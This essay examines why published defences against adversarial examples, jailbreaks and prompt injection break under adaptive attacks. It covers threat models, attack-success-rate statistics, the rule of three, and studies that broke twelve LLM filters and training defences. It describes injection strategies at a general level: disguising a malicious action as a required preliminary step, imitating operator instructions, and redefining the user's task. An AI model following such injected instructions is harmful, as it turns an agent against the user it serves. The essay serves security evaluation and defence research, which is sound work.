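# Why published defences break more easily than their builders expect

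## What a defence claims and what a test can show

In computer security, a defence is a method for stopping an attacker from making a system do something its owner does not want. Ciphers, spam filters and the safety training of chatbots are all defences. Many are published in a paper or product release, with a claim about which attacks they withstand and a test that supports it. Outsiders with no stake in the defence then often break it quickly, using techniques already known in the field. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) wrote in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that most published machine-learning defences against one well-studied class of attack had soon turned out to rest on wrong or incomplete tests. The builders, who designed the defences and ran the first tests, had reported success.

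### One filter, from design to published number

Builders of a filter that guards a chatbot against malicious instructions usually have two kinds of attack in mind. In a jailbreak, the person using the model tries to get an answer that the developer has trained it to refuse, such as help with a crime. The harm usually falls on the public. In a prompt injection, a third party hides instructions in something the model will read for a user, such as an email or a web page. The model may then follow those instructions, for instance by forwarding the user's files.

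*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes how builders commonly make such a filter. They take a small language model, train it on harmless messages and known attacks until it can tell the two apart, and place it in front of the chatbot, or behind it to check the answers. When the filter flags a message, the system drops it and returns a stock refusal. Much of the appeal is that builders don't have to change the chatbot itself.

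To test a defence, its builders collect attacks that have worked before, run them against the guarded chatbot and count how many succeed. The result is the attack success rate, the share of attack attempts, or of attack goals, that succeed against the defended system. One filter of this type, PIGuard, held the rate for a fixed set of prompt injections to 0.0% on every model tested in *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, which are models that can act through tools such as email and calendars.

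PIGuard and a similar filter also cut the agents' usefulness by a quarter to a half, because they removed harmless text that the agents needed for their tasks. A filter that blocked every message would score 0% too, so that score means little without a measure of usefulness. It also needs a description of the attacker. In the experiments of Nasr and colleagues, a program that kept revising its injections got past PIGuard 71% of the time. The 0% and 71% figures are both correct, but they come from tests with different attackers.

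### Threat models

A threat model states what the builder assumes the attacker wants, knows and can do. Schneier (1997), in *Why Cryptography Is Harder Than It Looks*, described it as what the system should protect, from whom, and for how long. Carlini and colleagues treat the threat model as part of the defence, because without one nobody can say what would count as a failure. An attacker with no limits could rewrite the model's internal numbers, which would defeat any filter.

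Researchers' clearest threat model comes from work on image classifiers, programs that label what a picture shows. An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered to make a machine-learning model get it wrong. The change can be so slight that a person still sees a panda while the model reports something else. To define "slight" exactly, researchers choose a measure of distance and a limit, usually written ε. The attacker may replace the image x with any image x′ whose distance from x is at most ε. Under one common distance measure, no pixel may change by more than ε.

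Researchers then report the model's robust accuracy, the share of inputs it still classifies correctly under attack. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), recommended running many attacks and scoring each image by the attack that works best on it. Suppose two attacks each fool the model on 30% of the images, but on different images. The model is 70% accurate against each attack alone, but an attacker who can use either one can fool it on 60% of the images, so its robust accuracy is 40%.

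The threat model also specifies what the attacker can see. With white-box access, the attacker knows everything about the model, including its parameters, and can compute how each small change to an input would affect the output. With black-box access, the attacker can only send inputs and observe results, which may include the model's numerical scores for each possible answer or be limited to the final text.

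Cryptographers settled long ago how much knowledge a builder should assume the attacker has. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch linguist, published six requirements for a military telegraph cipher. The second was that the system must not depend on secrecy, so that an enemy could steal it without causing trouble. *Kerckhoffs' Principle* (Petitcolas, 2023) gives the modern form, which is that security should rest on the choice of key alone and the builder should treat everything else as public. Claude Shannon shortened this to "the enemy knows the system". The principle does not oblige anyone to publish a design. The builder need only treat the method as public while creating it, as Petitcolas notes on his website.

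A builder may still keep small secrets if, as Carlini and colleagues require, they are easy to replace after a leak and an attacker cannot work them out by querying the system. Random numbers that the system draws afresh for every input meet both conditions, but one fixed random quantity added to every output does not, since an attacker can find it by subtraction. Most chatbot filters contain nothing that works like a key, so under Kerckhoffs's principle their builders can hide very little. Secrecy may not help much in any case. One defence that Nasr and colleagues attacked relied on a hidden instruction, and their program beat it 76% of the time without information about the design and 95% of the time with full information.

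### Moving second

The builders of the filter tested it against attacks that someone else had already written. This is a static test, which uses a fixed set of attacks made before the defence existed. In an adaptive attack, the attacker designs or tunes the attack against the particular defence under test. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* adds that the attacker, limited only by the threat model, starts work after the builder has completely specified the defence. If the builder then changes the defence, the attacker starts again with knowledge of the new version.

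Carlini (2018), in *Recommendations for Evaluating Adversarial Example Defenses*, used a toy cipher to explain why stopping old attacks proves so little. Rot-13 hides a message by moving every letter 13 places along the alphabet, and anyone can read it by moving the letters back. A builder could try to fix this by moving them 14 places instead. The known attack would then fail every time, but the cipher would be no more secure, because the attacker could move the letters back 14 places.

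The change to 14 does not look like cheating to the builder, who identified an attack, altered the design and confirmed that the attack stopped working. The same mistake is easy to make with filters, which builders often train on one collection of known attacks and test on a similar one. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports that, averaged over a group of defences for one small open model, the best attack succeeded 21.7% of the time in static tests and 41.8% in adaptive ones.

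Attackers have a second-mover advantage because they see the finished defence before choosing how to attack it. They can study the design, rule out the approaches it handles well and put all their effort into the rest. Schneier described the same imbalance in terms of coverage, since defenders must protect against every possible vulnerability and an attacker needs to find only one. Attackers can also ignore the builder's assumptions about how an attack will happen. Schneier's example was art thieves who got round good locks by cutting through the wall with a chain saw.

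How much of this advantage a test should grant is open to argument. Nasr and colleagues allow the attacker a great deal of computing power because they want to know whether a defence works at all, not how much trouble it causes. In their view, a defence that can be broken in a day on a cluster of ordinary graphics processors is not secure in the sense that a cipher is. Anthropic also tests its models against adaptive attackers, but in the July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 (the document that reports a model's safety tests) it calls its own threat model deliberately permissive, since real attackers usually do not know the exact set-up they face and risk getting caught with repeated attempts. Anthropic has an interest in that argument, but it is a fair one. A filter that only makes attacks slower and more expensive can be worth installing, and Nasr and colleagues themselves think detectors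 are useful against unsophisticated attackers. The problem arises when a builder claims that a filter stops attacks after showing only that it makes them slower or more expensive.

### The gap between the claim and the test

Let S(a) be the probability that an attack a succeeds against the defence, and let A be the set of all attacks that the threat model permits. A security claim is about the largest value of S(a) over all of A. The builder tries a finite set T of attacks from A and reports the largest value of S(a) in T or, more often, the average. Because T is only part of A, either figure is just a lower bound on the attacker's best success rate, and anyone relying on the defence needs an upper bound.

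Carlini and colleagues call robustness a negative goal because the builder has to show that no attack works. Ordinary engineering tests don't have to show this. Schneier observed that if a word processor prints a page, then printing works, but a safe that opens to the right combination may still open to a safecracker. He concluded that no test can prove the absence of flaws. The best a tester can do is try as hard as possible and, in the words of Nasr and colleagues, "fail to prove that the defense is broken".

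Cryptographers can sometimes support a security claim with a proof instead of relying on tests alone. They define security against every attacker with limited computing power, then show that anyone who broke the scheme could also solve a mathematical problem that cryptographers believe is hard. Nobody has a comparable definition of a malicious instruction, so the builder of a chatbot filter has to rely on testing.

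Random testing is a particularly poor substitute for searching for failures as an attacker would. Carlini and colleagues imagine a system that fails one time in a billion. A tester who tries a million random cases has just under a 0.1% chance of seeing the failure, and would almost certainly report that the system never fails. An attacker who works backwards from the failure may find it in an afternoon.

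### What the percentage counts

A published rate also depends on how success is judged. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested eight jailbreak methods on three open models and scored the answers in several ways. One method translated requests into languages with little training data. It succeeded 96.0% of the time when a program checked the answers for stock refusal phrases, but 2.7% when a language model judged whether they were specific and convincing. Many of the supposed successes from one model were just the request translated back into English.

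*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that a measured attack success rate estimates an underlying probability, which depends on the attacker's conditions, the range of harmful goals and the definition of success. If two papers differ in any of these, comparing their rates is like comparing three-year survival under one medical treatment with two-year survival under another. In a common case, a new defence's result against static attacks looks better than an older defence's result against adaptive attacks, but the comparison does not show which defence is stronger.

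Whether successes are counted by attempt or by goal matters as much. Anthropic ran an attack program, tuned on earlier models, against Claude Opus 5 in 40 coding scenarios, with 200 attempts in each. With the model's extended reasoning on and additional safeguards off, 0.56% of attempts succeeded, but at least one attempt succeeded in 13 of the 40 scenarios, about a third.

### Two hundred tries and two thousand

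Suppose that each attempt to get past a filter independently has a 0.5% chance of success. If the builder makes 200 attempts, the chance that they all fail is 0.995^200, or about 37%, and in that case the builder can truthfully publish a success rate of 0%. If an attacker then makes 2,000 attempts, the chance that they all fail is 0.995^2000, or less than 1 in 20,000. The difference comes entirely from the number of attempts, and requires no mistake by the builder or clever idea from the attacker.

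An attacker who makes n independent attempts, each with success probability p, succeeds at least once with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n. Nguyen and colleagues give another example, an attack that works 1% of the time and has about a 60% chance of working at least once in 90 tries. Even a defence whose accuracy sounds respectable can be vulnerable to repeated attempts. Carlini said in *The Adversarial Mind*, an interview on The Cognitive Revolution, that 70% accuracy under attack means to an attacker "try 4 times and probably 1 of them works". The formula gives a 76% chance of at least one success in those four tries.

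If an event has not happened in n independent trials, one can be 95% confident that its probability is at most about 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended this rule in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* to surgeons reporting new operations with no serious complications. They credit it to the statistician J. A. Hanley, who called it the rule of three in 1983. The upper limit on the probability, p, solves (1 − p)^n = 0.05. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and ln 0.05 is very nearly −3, so p ≈ 3/n.

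For the builder who saw no successes in 200 attempts, the upper bound is 1.5%, three times the true rate. To rule out a rate of 0.5%, the builder would have needed about 600 attempts, all unsuccessful. Eypasch and colleagues applied this rule of three to published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had a particular serious injury, and found that some series were too small to exclude a risk of 12%.

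The rule is sound for patients but goes wrong for attackers because it assumes independent trials, and many attacks are variants of one another. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes a study of automated attack tools in which one tool produced 7,132 working injections and another 4,282. The researchers concluded that many were rewordings of a few tricks, and the model they retrained on the larger set was easier to hijack. They used these injections for training, but a test set built the same way would have the same flaw. A builder who divided 3 by 7,132 would get a reassuring but meaningless figure, because the number of independent trials might be closer to a dozen.

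Even without rewordings, the bound can depend heavily on what counts as a trial. Anthropic recorded no successful injection against Claude Opus 5 with its strongest safeguards on, in 129 web-browsing scenarios with 10 attempts each. Dividing 3 by the 1,290 attempts gives a bound of 0.23%. If attempts within a scenario resemble one another, it is safer to divide by the 129 scenarios, which gives 2.3%.

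A deeper problem is that the rule bounds the rate only for the kind of trials the tester ran, so it carries over to new cases only if they come from the same source. An attacker, unlike a surgeon's next patient, searches for the case that will defeat the technique. Suppose the 0.5% is an average over known attacks, where 199 in every 200 never work and one unusual kind always does. A builder who samples known attacks at random sees the same odds as before, but an attacker who finds the unusual kind can then succeed every time.

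Measured results show that the risk per attempt is uneven. If each of Anthropic's 40 coding scenarios had carried the same 0.56% risk per attempt, 200 attempts would have broken about 27 of them, but only 13 broke. Some scenarios were far easier to break than the average and others far harder. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a similar pattern in a late-2025 test of that older model. A single strong attack got through 4.7% of the time, ten attempts 33.6% and a hundred attempts 63%. If the attempts had been independent, the last two figures would have been 38% and over 99%. The formula for independent attempts can therefore overstate what blind repetition achieves, and it puts no limit on what an attacker achieves by learning from each failure.

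This is why even a long record of failed attacks needs careful reading. Irarrázaval (2026), in *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant*, invited the public to email his assistant and trick it into revealing a secret file. More than 6,000 emails arrived from over 2,000 people, and the secret never leaked. The rule of three would put the success rate below 0.05%, but the attempts were not independent. One participant sent 20 variations in four minutes, and for part of the experiment the assistant read emails in batches, so an obvious attack made it more likely to catch the next. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about prompt injection, welcomed the result as a sign that training had made such attacks much harder, but added that 6,000 failures offer no guarantee against someone with a more sophisticated approach. A record of failed attacks is stronger evidence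 when the attacker adapts throughout the test. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), an attack program that learned from each response made 15,000 attempts on a check written in ordinary code, which inspected every answer before the user saw it, and extracted nothing. That is good evidence, but it covers only the attacks that one program tried.

### A broken defence and a surprised builder

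The second-mover advantage largely explains why defences break, but it explains much less about why their builders expected them to hold. The reasoning above doesn't depend on hindsight. Kerckhoffs published in 1883, the rule of three dates from 1983, and builders of machine-learning defences have had explicit advice to attack their own designs since at least 2018. After 200 failed attacks, a well-calibrated builder, one whose confidence matches how often such claims turn out to be true, would report a success rate probably below 1.5% for attacks of the kind tried and an unknown rate for attackers who had read the paper. That builder would not be surprised if the defence broke a month later.

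Some builders do attack their own defences. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) credits the teams behind CaMeL and Progent for doing so in print, but warns that the field still bases its confidence on a test method with a known blind spot. Since the information is available and some builders use it, we still need to explain why others are surprised when their defences break. One possible explanation is Schneier's law, which says that anyone can design a security system that they themselves cannot break. Attachment to work already done may also contribute.

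Some builders may not have been surprised. Someone who fully expects a defence to break may still publish a 0% attack success rate because reviewers and customers reward it. In that case, the explanation is incentives rather than judgement. To tell these cases apart, we would need to know what builders expected before the attack, and we cannot learn that from a reported success rate.

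## What happened when outsiders attacked published defences

Since 2017, researchers have attacked published defences in batches, first for image classifiers and later for language models. In most batches, nearly every defence lost much of its reported strength. How far these results apply to other published defences depends partly on how the attackers chose their targets, and their selection methods varied.

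### Image classifiers, 2017 to 2020

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, attacked ten methods for detecting adversarial examples, proposed in seven papers over the previous year. The builders assumed that altered images differ measurably from natural ones. For each detector, Carlini and Wagner wrote a mathematical objective for an attack program to optimize. They broke all ten, with white-box access and with black-box access. Many of the detectors also missed adversarial examples made by an attacker who knew nothing about the detector, so a better static test would have exposed those detectors.

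A year later, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, by Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, examined all nine papers at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, that claimed white-box robustness without a formal proof. Seven of the nine depended on the same flaw.

An attacker with white-box access usually follows the gradient, which shows how a slight change to each pixel would affect the model's error. The attack program changes the image slightly in the direction that most increases the error, recalculates the gradient and repeats, sometimes thousands of times. The seven defences spoiled the gradient. Some included a step such as rounding, which has no useful gradient. Others changed the image or the network at random, so the gradient differed each time it was calculated. Others ran such a long chain of computations that the gradient shrank almost to zero or became extremely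 large. The builders recorded a success when the attack program got stuck, even though adversarial images still existed.

Athalye and his co-authors developed fairly simple new techniques to find inputs that fooled the defences. When a step had no gradient, they ran the defence as normal but calculated the gradient as if a smoother step had replaced it. When a defence used randomness, they averaged the gradient over many random draws. They broke six of the seven defences completely and one partly.

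One of the defences turned each pixel value into a string of ones and zeros. Its builders combined it with adversarial training, in which a model trains on adversarial examples until it classifies them correctly, and reported a robust accuracy of 80%. The new attack cut that to 30%, which is less than adversarial training achieves on its own. In the builders' own tests, adversarial images made on a different model had already reduced accuracy to 67%, while their white-box attack left it at 80%. An attacker with full access to the model should do at least as well as one without it, so the white-box attack was probably failing for reasons unrelated to security.

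Builders responded by running adaptive attacks themselves. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, estimated that the share of defence papers with an adaptive attack rose from close to zero in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They chose thirteen recent defences from the three main machine-learning conferences and got past all of them, this time using only well-known techniques. The builders had tested almost all of these defences adaptively. Every team of builders agreed that the attacks worked, except one that did not reply.

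The builders had often reused an adaptive attack that broke some earlier defence, without tailoring it to their own. Some had also made the attack too complicated. One detector ran two checks on each image, and its builders tried to beat both with a sum of four objectives, which an attack program is unlikely to satisfy together. They had also left the usual normalising step out of their version of a standard attack, which they later said was intentional. Tramèr and colleagues made an image that the model misclassified with high confidence, then moved it gradually back towards the original until it passed both checks. This cut the model's accuracy on a common set of small images to 0%.

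Other reported robustness figures were too high because the builders' attacks were weak. In *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) ran the same four attacks, with the same settings, on more than 50 models from 35 defences and lowered almost all the robustness estimates.

These old techniques still work on commercial products. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) used methods known for about a decade to alter images so that chatbots would misidentify people or miss sexual content. They developed the images on freely available models and succeeded between 22% and 100% of the time across six products.

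### Twelve defences for language models

When attention moved to jailbreaks and prompt injection, many builders went back to static tests. Nasr and colleagues judged that the builders' adaptive testing was worse than that of image researchers a decade earlier. In October 2025 the team published attacks on twelve defences, in a paper that later appeared at USENIX Security 2026, a major security conference.

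The defences fall into four families:

- **Prompting.** Spotlighting uses special markers to separate trusted text from the rest, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. RPO adds a passage that a program has tuned to block harmful requests.
- **Training.** The builders of Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign trained a model on examples of attacks so that it would learn to resist them.
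- **Filters.** Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor are separate detectors that check what goes into or comes out of the model.
- **Secret knowledge.** Data Sentinel asks a model to repeat a secret word while it reads suspect text, and treats a failure to do so as a sign of an attack. MELON runs an agent a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's, and raises an alarm if the agent takes the same actions anyway.

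The attackers used four methods, which all follow the same cycle. An attacker proposes some text, scores how close it came to working, then keeps the best candidates and revises them. In the gradient method, a program uses the model's internal numbers to choose which pieces of text to replace. Nasr and colleagues found this unreliable on language models and used it only against RPO. In reinforcement learning, a language model writes the attacks, and a training program adjusts it to favour whatever has scored well. In search, a language model rewrites the best of a pool of earlier attempts and another model grades the results, with up to 800 queries to the target. The fourth method was a public contest.

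An ordinary attacker could have copied the search attacks more easily than the reinforcement learning attacks. The search attacks used Gemini 2.5 Pro, a commercial model, and a method based on open-source code. The reinforcement learning attacks relied on a private model with no safety training, which few outsiders could obtain.

MetaSecAlign's builders had reported a 2% attack success rate on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do office and travel tasks while reading text that may contain injections, but the search attack succeeded 96% of the time. The reinforcement learning attack succeeded 98% of the time against RPO and every time against Circuit Breakers and StruQ. It also got past Data Sentinel every time, although Data Sentinel's builders had reported that it missed almost no attacks. Nasr and colleagues checked their results by hand because the attack programs sometimes earned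 high scores without succeeding. Against StruQ, for example, a program learned to repeat a phrase many times, which made the model more likely to echo it.

They also compared one fixed attack with the search attack on AgentDojo, using several models and defences. The table gives the attack success rates for two of the models.

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, fixed attack | GPT-5 Mini, search |
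|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

GPT-5 Mini resisted the fixed attack every time without any defence. A builder who tested a useless filter on that model could therefore have truthfully reported a 0% attack success rate. Even on Gemini 2.5 Pro, where the fixed attack sometimes worked, most of the defences had little effect on it.

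Some results in the table support the builders. PIGuard cut the search attack's success by 29 percentage points on Gemini 2.5 Pro and by 26 on GPT-5 Mini, but with a large loss of usefulness. Spotlighting made almost no difference on Gemini 2.5 Pro but cut the rate on GPT-5 Mini from 75% to 47%. Nasr and colleagues believe that a larger budget would have brought the rates on GPT-5 Mini close to those on the other models, which is plausible, but they did not test it. When the search succeeded, it needed few attempts, with a median of 13 to 110 queries before the first success, depending on the defence and model.

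Many of the successful injections presented the malicious action as a routine step that the agent had to complete before it could help the user. Prompt Sandwiching, which reminds the agent of the user's request, does little to stop these. Other successful injections imitated instructions from the system's operator, or redefined the user's task so that the attacker's version looked like a clarification. Nasr and colleagues noticed no completely new strategy among those the search program tried.

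### Five hundred people against the same defences

For the fourth method, Nasr and colleagues ran an online contest with over 500 participants, $20,000 in prizes and 40 challenges. Each participant tried to plant an injection that would make an agent carry out a specific harmful action. Participants could see the agent's reasoning and actions, but they did not know which model they were attacking or whether it had a defence. Shorter attacks scored higher, to encourage participants to keep improving attacks that already worked.

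The participants collectively beat every challenge, including the 29 scenarios that the search program also attempted. The program succeeded in 69% of those. This compares a crowd with a single run of the program, and Nasr and colleagues point out that the program would probably have done better with several independent runs. Of the three people who attempted all 29 scenarios, the best succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the program.

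In one challenge, 11.1% of submissions succeeded against an undefended version of Gemini 2.5 Pro. When MELON protected the model, participants still broke through, but with only 0.4% of submissions.

However, success rates per submission are a poor measure of a defence's strength. In the PromptGuard challenge, submissions succeeded more often with the filter than without it on five of the six models, and on one of those five the rate was 23.8% with it and 9.3% without. A filter that only blocks text is unlikely to make attacks easier. More likely, the two groups of submissions came from people with different levels of skill or practice, or a few participants resubmitted variants of an attack that worked.

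### Fixed and adaptive attackers in other tests

Other teams have found similar gaps. Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, tested eight defences on agents built from two small open models. Against the first agent, ordinary injections succeeded 56% of the time with no defence and 12% with one of the better defences, which trained the model on failed attacks. After a program tuned strings of text to each defence, the attacks succeeded more than 50% of the time against all eight. Against the second agent, ordinary injections succeeded only 9% of the time with no defence, but the tuned attacks exceeded 50% there too. Against the first agent, one detector caught 61% of the ordinary injections but only 1% of the tuned ones.

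Zhan and colleagues gave their attacker white-box access, which few real attackers have against a commercial agent, and used only 100 test cases. They also compared the tuned attacks on defended agents with ordinary attacks on undefended ones. The results show that an attacker can get past each defence, but not how much harder the defence made the attack.

More recent experiments measure how much attackers gain by adapting. Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026), in *Adaptive Adversaries*, set three commercial models against one another as attackers and defenders in 945 contests across 21 scenarios. The attacker had up to 15 rounds and remembered earlier ones, while the defender started afresh each round. Attackers succeeded in the first round in 0% to 1% of contests, depending on the defender. Over 15 rounds, they succeeded in 7.9% to 16.8%, and the success rates were still rising when the rounds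 ran out.

Some of that increase could have come from extra attempts. To check this, Jain and colleagues gave two kinds of attacker 15 attempts each in three scenarios. Attackers who could see their earlier attempts and the responses succeeded in 13 of 36 contests, and attackers who could not see them succeeded in none.

They also replayed successful attacks, word for word, in new sessions. The attacks worked in 67% of trials against the model they had originally beaten and in 12% against the other two. Collections of known attacks make weak tests partly because an attack is often specific to the model it was found on. A builder who uses one to test a different system may see it fail for reasons unrelated to the defence.

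Adaptive attackers succeeded far more often in a test of agents that operate web pages. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, created 360 pages with pop-ups that looked like ordinary requests to sign in, prove one was human or allow notifications. An attack program revised each page for up to ten rounds, using feedback from the defence. On average it succeeded about 92% of the time, both across 10 defence set-ups for agents that see only the screen and across 11 for agents that also read the page's structure. Some of the defences lacked information they needed, because the harmful destination was never visible on screen. Part of the 92% may reflect this gap rather than the attacker's adaptation.

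Independent teams do not always get the same attack success rates for the same defence. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* reports tests of PIGuard, MELON and MetaSecAlign on a small open model, where static attacks rarely succeeded and adaptive ones succeeded up to 50% of the time. Nasr and colleagues had reached 49% to 96%, depending on the defence and the model. Both teams found that adaptive attacks succeed more often than static ones, but the size of the gap depends on the attacker's skill and budget.

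An adaptive attack can still be weak. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) reports that an existing adaptive tool broke only 2 of 80 scenarios against one of Google's models, and that giving it more turns did not help. A different adaptive attacker broke 6 of the 80 within 25 queries. A builder who relied on the first tool would have run an adaptive test, as the guidelines recommend, but underestimated the risk by at least a factor of three.

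The paper on the *RAISED* defence (2026) reports a related problem. The adaptive attack tool it used never came close enough to success against most of the defended models to learn from its attempts. The paper states that a failed run "is not evidence of adaptive robustness" and limits its claim to static attacks.

### Defences that kept some of their strength

In July 2026, the non-profit research group FAR.AI published *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), which compared the safeguards on four leading commercial models. The researchers looked for universal jailbreaks, which they defined as methods that worked on at least 75% of harmful requests in a field such as biological weapons or hacking. They collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, mostly from papers, code repositories and online forums, then tried 1,000 random combinations and 500 that an experienced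 attacker had put together.

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that random combinations produced 63 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, while an expert's combinations produced 385 and 231. It estimates that finding one by random search would cost about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Neither kind of combination produced one for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. The announcement estimates that if one exists, an attacker using the same approach would probably have to spend more than $14,000 to find it.

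This is good evidence that outsiders do not always break published safeguards quickly with known techniques, and it suggests that builders can improve. Timm and colleagues attribute the strong results to more than a year of work on several layers of defence. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies, whose team has tested safeguards with most of the leading AI companies, reported only a weak correlation between a model's general ability and its resistance to jailbreaks (R² = 0.097). If more capable models are not automatically more resistant, the companies that achieved resistance must have worked on it specifically.

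But the comparison was a static test. Timm and colleagues left out methods that revise an attack in response to the target model, because running them across so many requests would have cost too much, and they acknowledge that these methods can be particularly effective against the strongest models. The random search could also have missed universal jailbreaks. It had no successes in 1,000 trials, which by the rule of three puts the upper bound on its success rate at 0.3%. The building blocks can be combined in over 100 million ways, so even if 100,000 of those combinations were universal jailbreaks, the search would have had more than a one-in-three chance of missing them all. FAR.AI says the result "is not a certificate of safety".

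The best current models also hold up better against adaptive attackers than the systems in the 2025 tests. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, the most robust model, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, faced attacks from another copy of itself. It resisted 87% of attacks when the attacker had 150 queries and 66% at the largest budget. The search attack that Nasr and colleagues used in 2025 beat an undefended Gemini 2.5 Pro in every scenario, with a median of 13 queries. The two teams used different scenarios, so their results don't show exactly how much of the difference is progress. An attacker who succeeds a third of the time is still a serious problem for someone whose agent reads email from strangers.

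Among image defences, adversarial training has the best record. In the 2018 re-tests, the strongest version kept 47% accuracy against attacks that changed each pixel by up to about 3% of its range, which was close to what its builders had reported. Another paper that used a form of adversarial training claimed only about 16% accuracy against smaller changes, and that claim also held up. The builders of both defences had tested them against strong attacks before publishing. Neither defence makes image classifiers safe, since even the better one fails on more than half the attacked images.

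One of the thirteen defences from 2020 also remained partly effective. It used adversarial training to create a separate detector for each class of image, and accepted an image only if the relevant detector was confident. The builders' adaptive attack tried to fool the detectors for all the wrong classes at once, although an attacker only needs to fool one. Tramèr and colleagues targeted one wrong class at a time, and cut robust accuracy from 55% to 37% in one version of the defence and from 30% to 11% in another.

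Some of the strongest designs do not depend on a model's ability to recognise attacks. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* tested nine set-ups. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually leaked its secrets, and only a check written in ordinary code held. That method suits a secret that a program can search for, but a check for a harmful email that looks ordinary would be much harder to write.

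### Which defences never get attacked

Attackers have reasons to avoid defences that look strong. Nasr and colleagues left out a group of defences in which the agent decides on its actions before it reads any untrusted text, because their attack was bound to fail in most of the scenarios. They gave the fair reason that such defences suit only some tasks and make agents noticeably less useful. But the failure rate of twelve out of twelve therefore covers only defences that the attackers thought they could attack.

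In the 2018 study, Athalye and his co-authors left out two defences from the same conference that came with proofs and one that claimed only black-box security. If we assume all three would have held, a rough corrected figure is 7 of 12 defences broken or weakened (58%) instead of 7 of 9 (78%). That is still a poor record for work that had passed expert review. The 2020 result for thirteen defences is harder to correct, because Tramèr and colleagues picked them to illustrate different ideas. They did report on every defence they initially selected, so they were not hiding failed attacks.

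We know much less about attacks that nobody published. Suppose outsiders attack 40 defences, break 20 and write papers only about those 20. Readers would see only successes, even though half the attacks failed. Researchers have a reason to do this, since a failed attack usually makes a less interesting paper. Tramèr and colleagues noted something similar within published papers, which typically describe the attack that finally worked and leave out the ones that didn't. Nobody has measured how often outsiders fail to break a defence and don't report it.

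Some successful attacks also go unreported, which would make defences look stronger than they are. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that researchers who get past a commercial model's safeguards have no safe and reliable way to tell the company, so some presumably say nothing. The published record probably exaggerates how often attacks succeed against academic defences, but for commercial products it could overstate or understate their success.

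The word "broken" also covers very different results. Tramèr and colleagues counted a drop in accuracy from 55% to 37% as a successful attack because they aimed to show that the original evaluation was inadequate. That is a reasonable standard for judging a test, but someone deciding whether to install the defence would want to know that it kept two-thirds of its reported accuracy. Several other defences kept none, and the two kinds of result should not be combined into a single failure rate.

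### What builders expected

None of these re-evaluations recorded how confident the builders were, before the attack, that their defences would hold, and no other study seems to have asked them. That leaves only the reported success rates as evidence, and these are an imperfect proxy for what the builders believed.

The closest thing to a recorded forecast comes from one of the 2018 defences, which resized and padded each image at random before classifying it. Its builders tested several attacks, the best of which cut accuracy to 32.8%. They considered a stronger attack that would account for many more of the random variations, but dismissed it as "computationally impossible" and said it might not work anyway. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, the attackers made this kind of attack feasible by averaging over a sample of the variations, and reduced accuracy to 0.0%.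 This is one sentence from one paper, though, and people arguing for their own method may write more confidently than they feel.

Outside attackers can misjudge defences too. Tramèr and colleagues were among the most experienced attackers in the field and had no stake in the set of adversarially trained detectors. Yet before they attacked it, they thought its builders seemed to have done everything right, and they expected it to resist. They changed their minds only after they examined the builders' adaptive attack closely and noticed that it was aimed at the wrong target.

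## Why builders miss flaws in their own designs

The builders of those detectors attacked their own defence before publishing it and still missed its flaw. Attachment to a design can stop a builder from looking hard enough, but builders who sincerely want to find flaws also miss them. Codebreakers noticed this long before electronic computers existed.

### From Babbage to Schneier's law

In his 1864 autobiography, Charles Babbage, the English mathematician who designed early mechanical computers, wrote that everyone with a slight knowledge of codebreaking is convinced they can construct a cipher that nobody else can break. He added that the cleverer the person, the stronger the conviction, and admitted that he had held this belief himself for many years. MacTutor's *Charles Babbage and deciphering codes* reprints the passage.

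Charles Babbage once discussed ciphers with Davies Gilbert, a president of the Royal Society, and each claimed to have an unbreakable one. When they compared notes, they found that they had invented the same cipher, and both became more confident in it.

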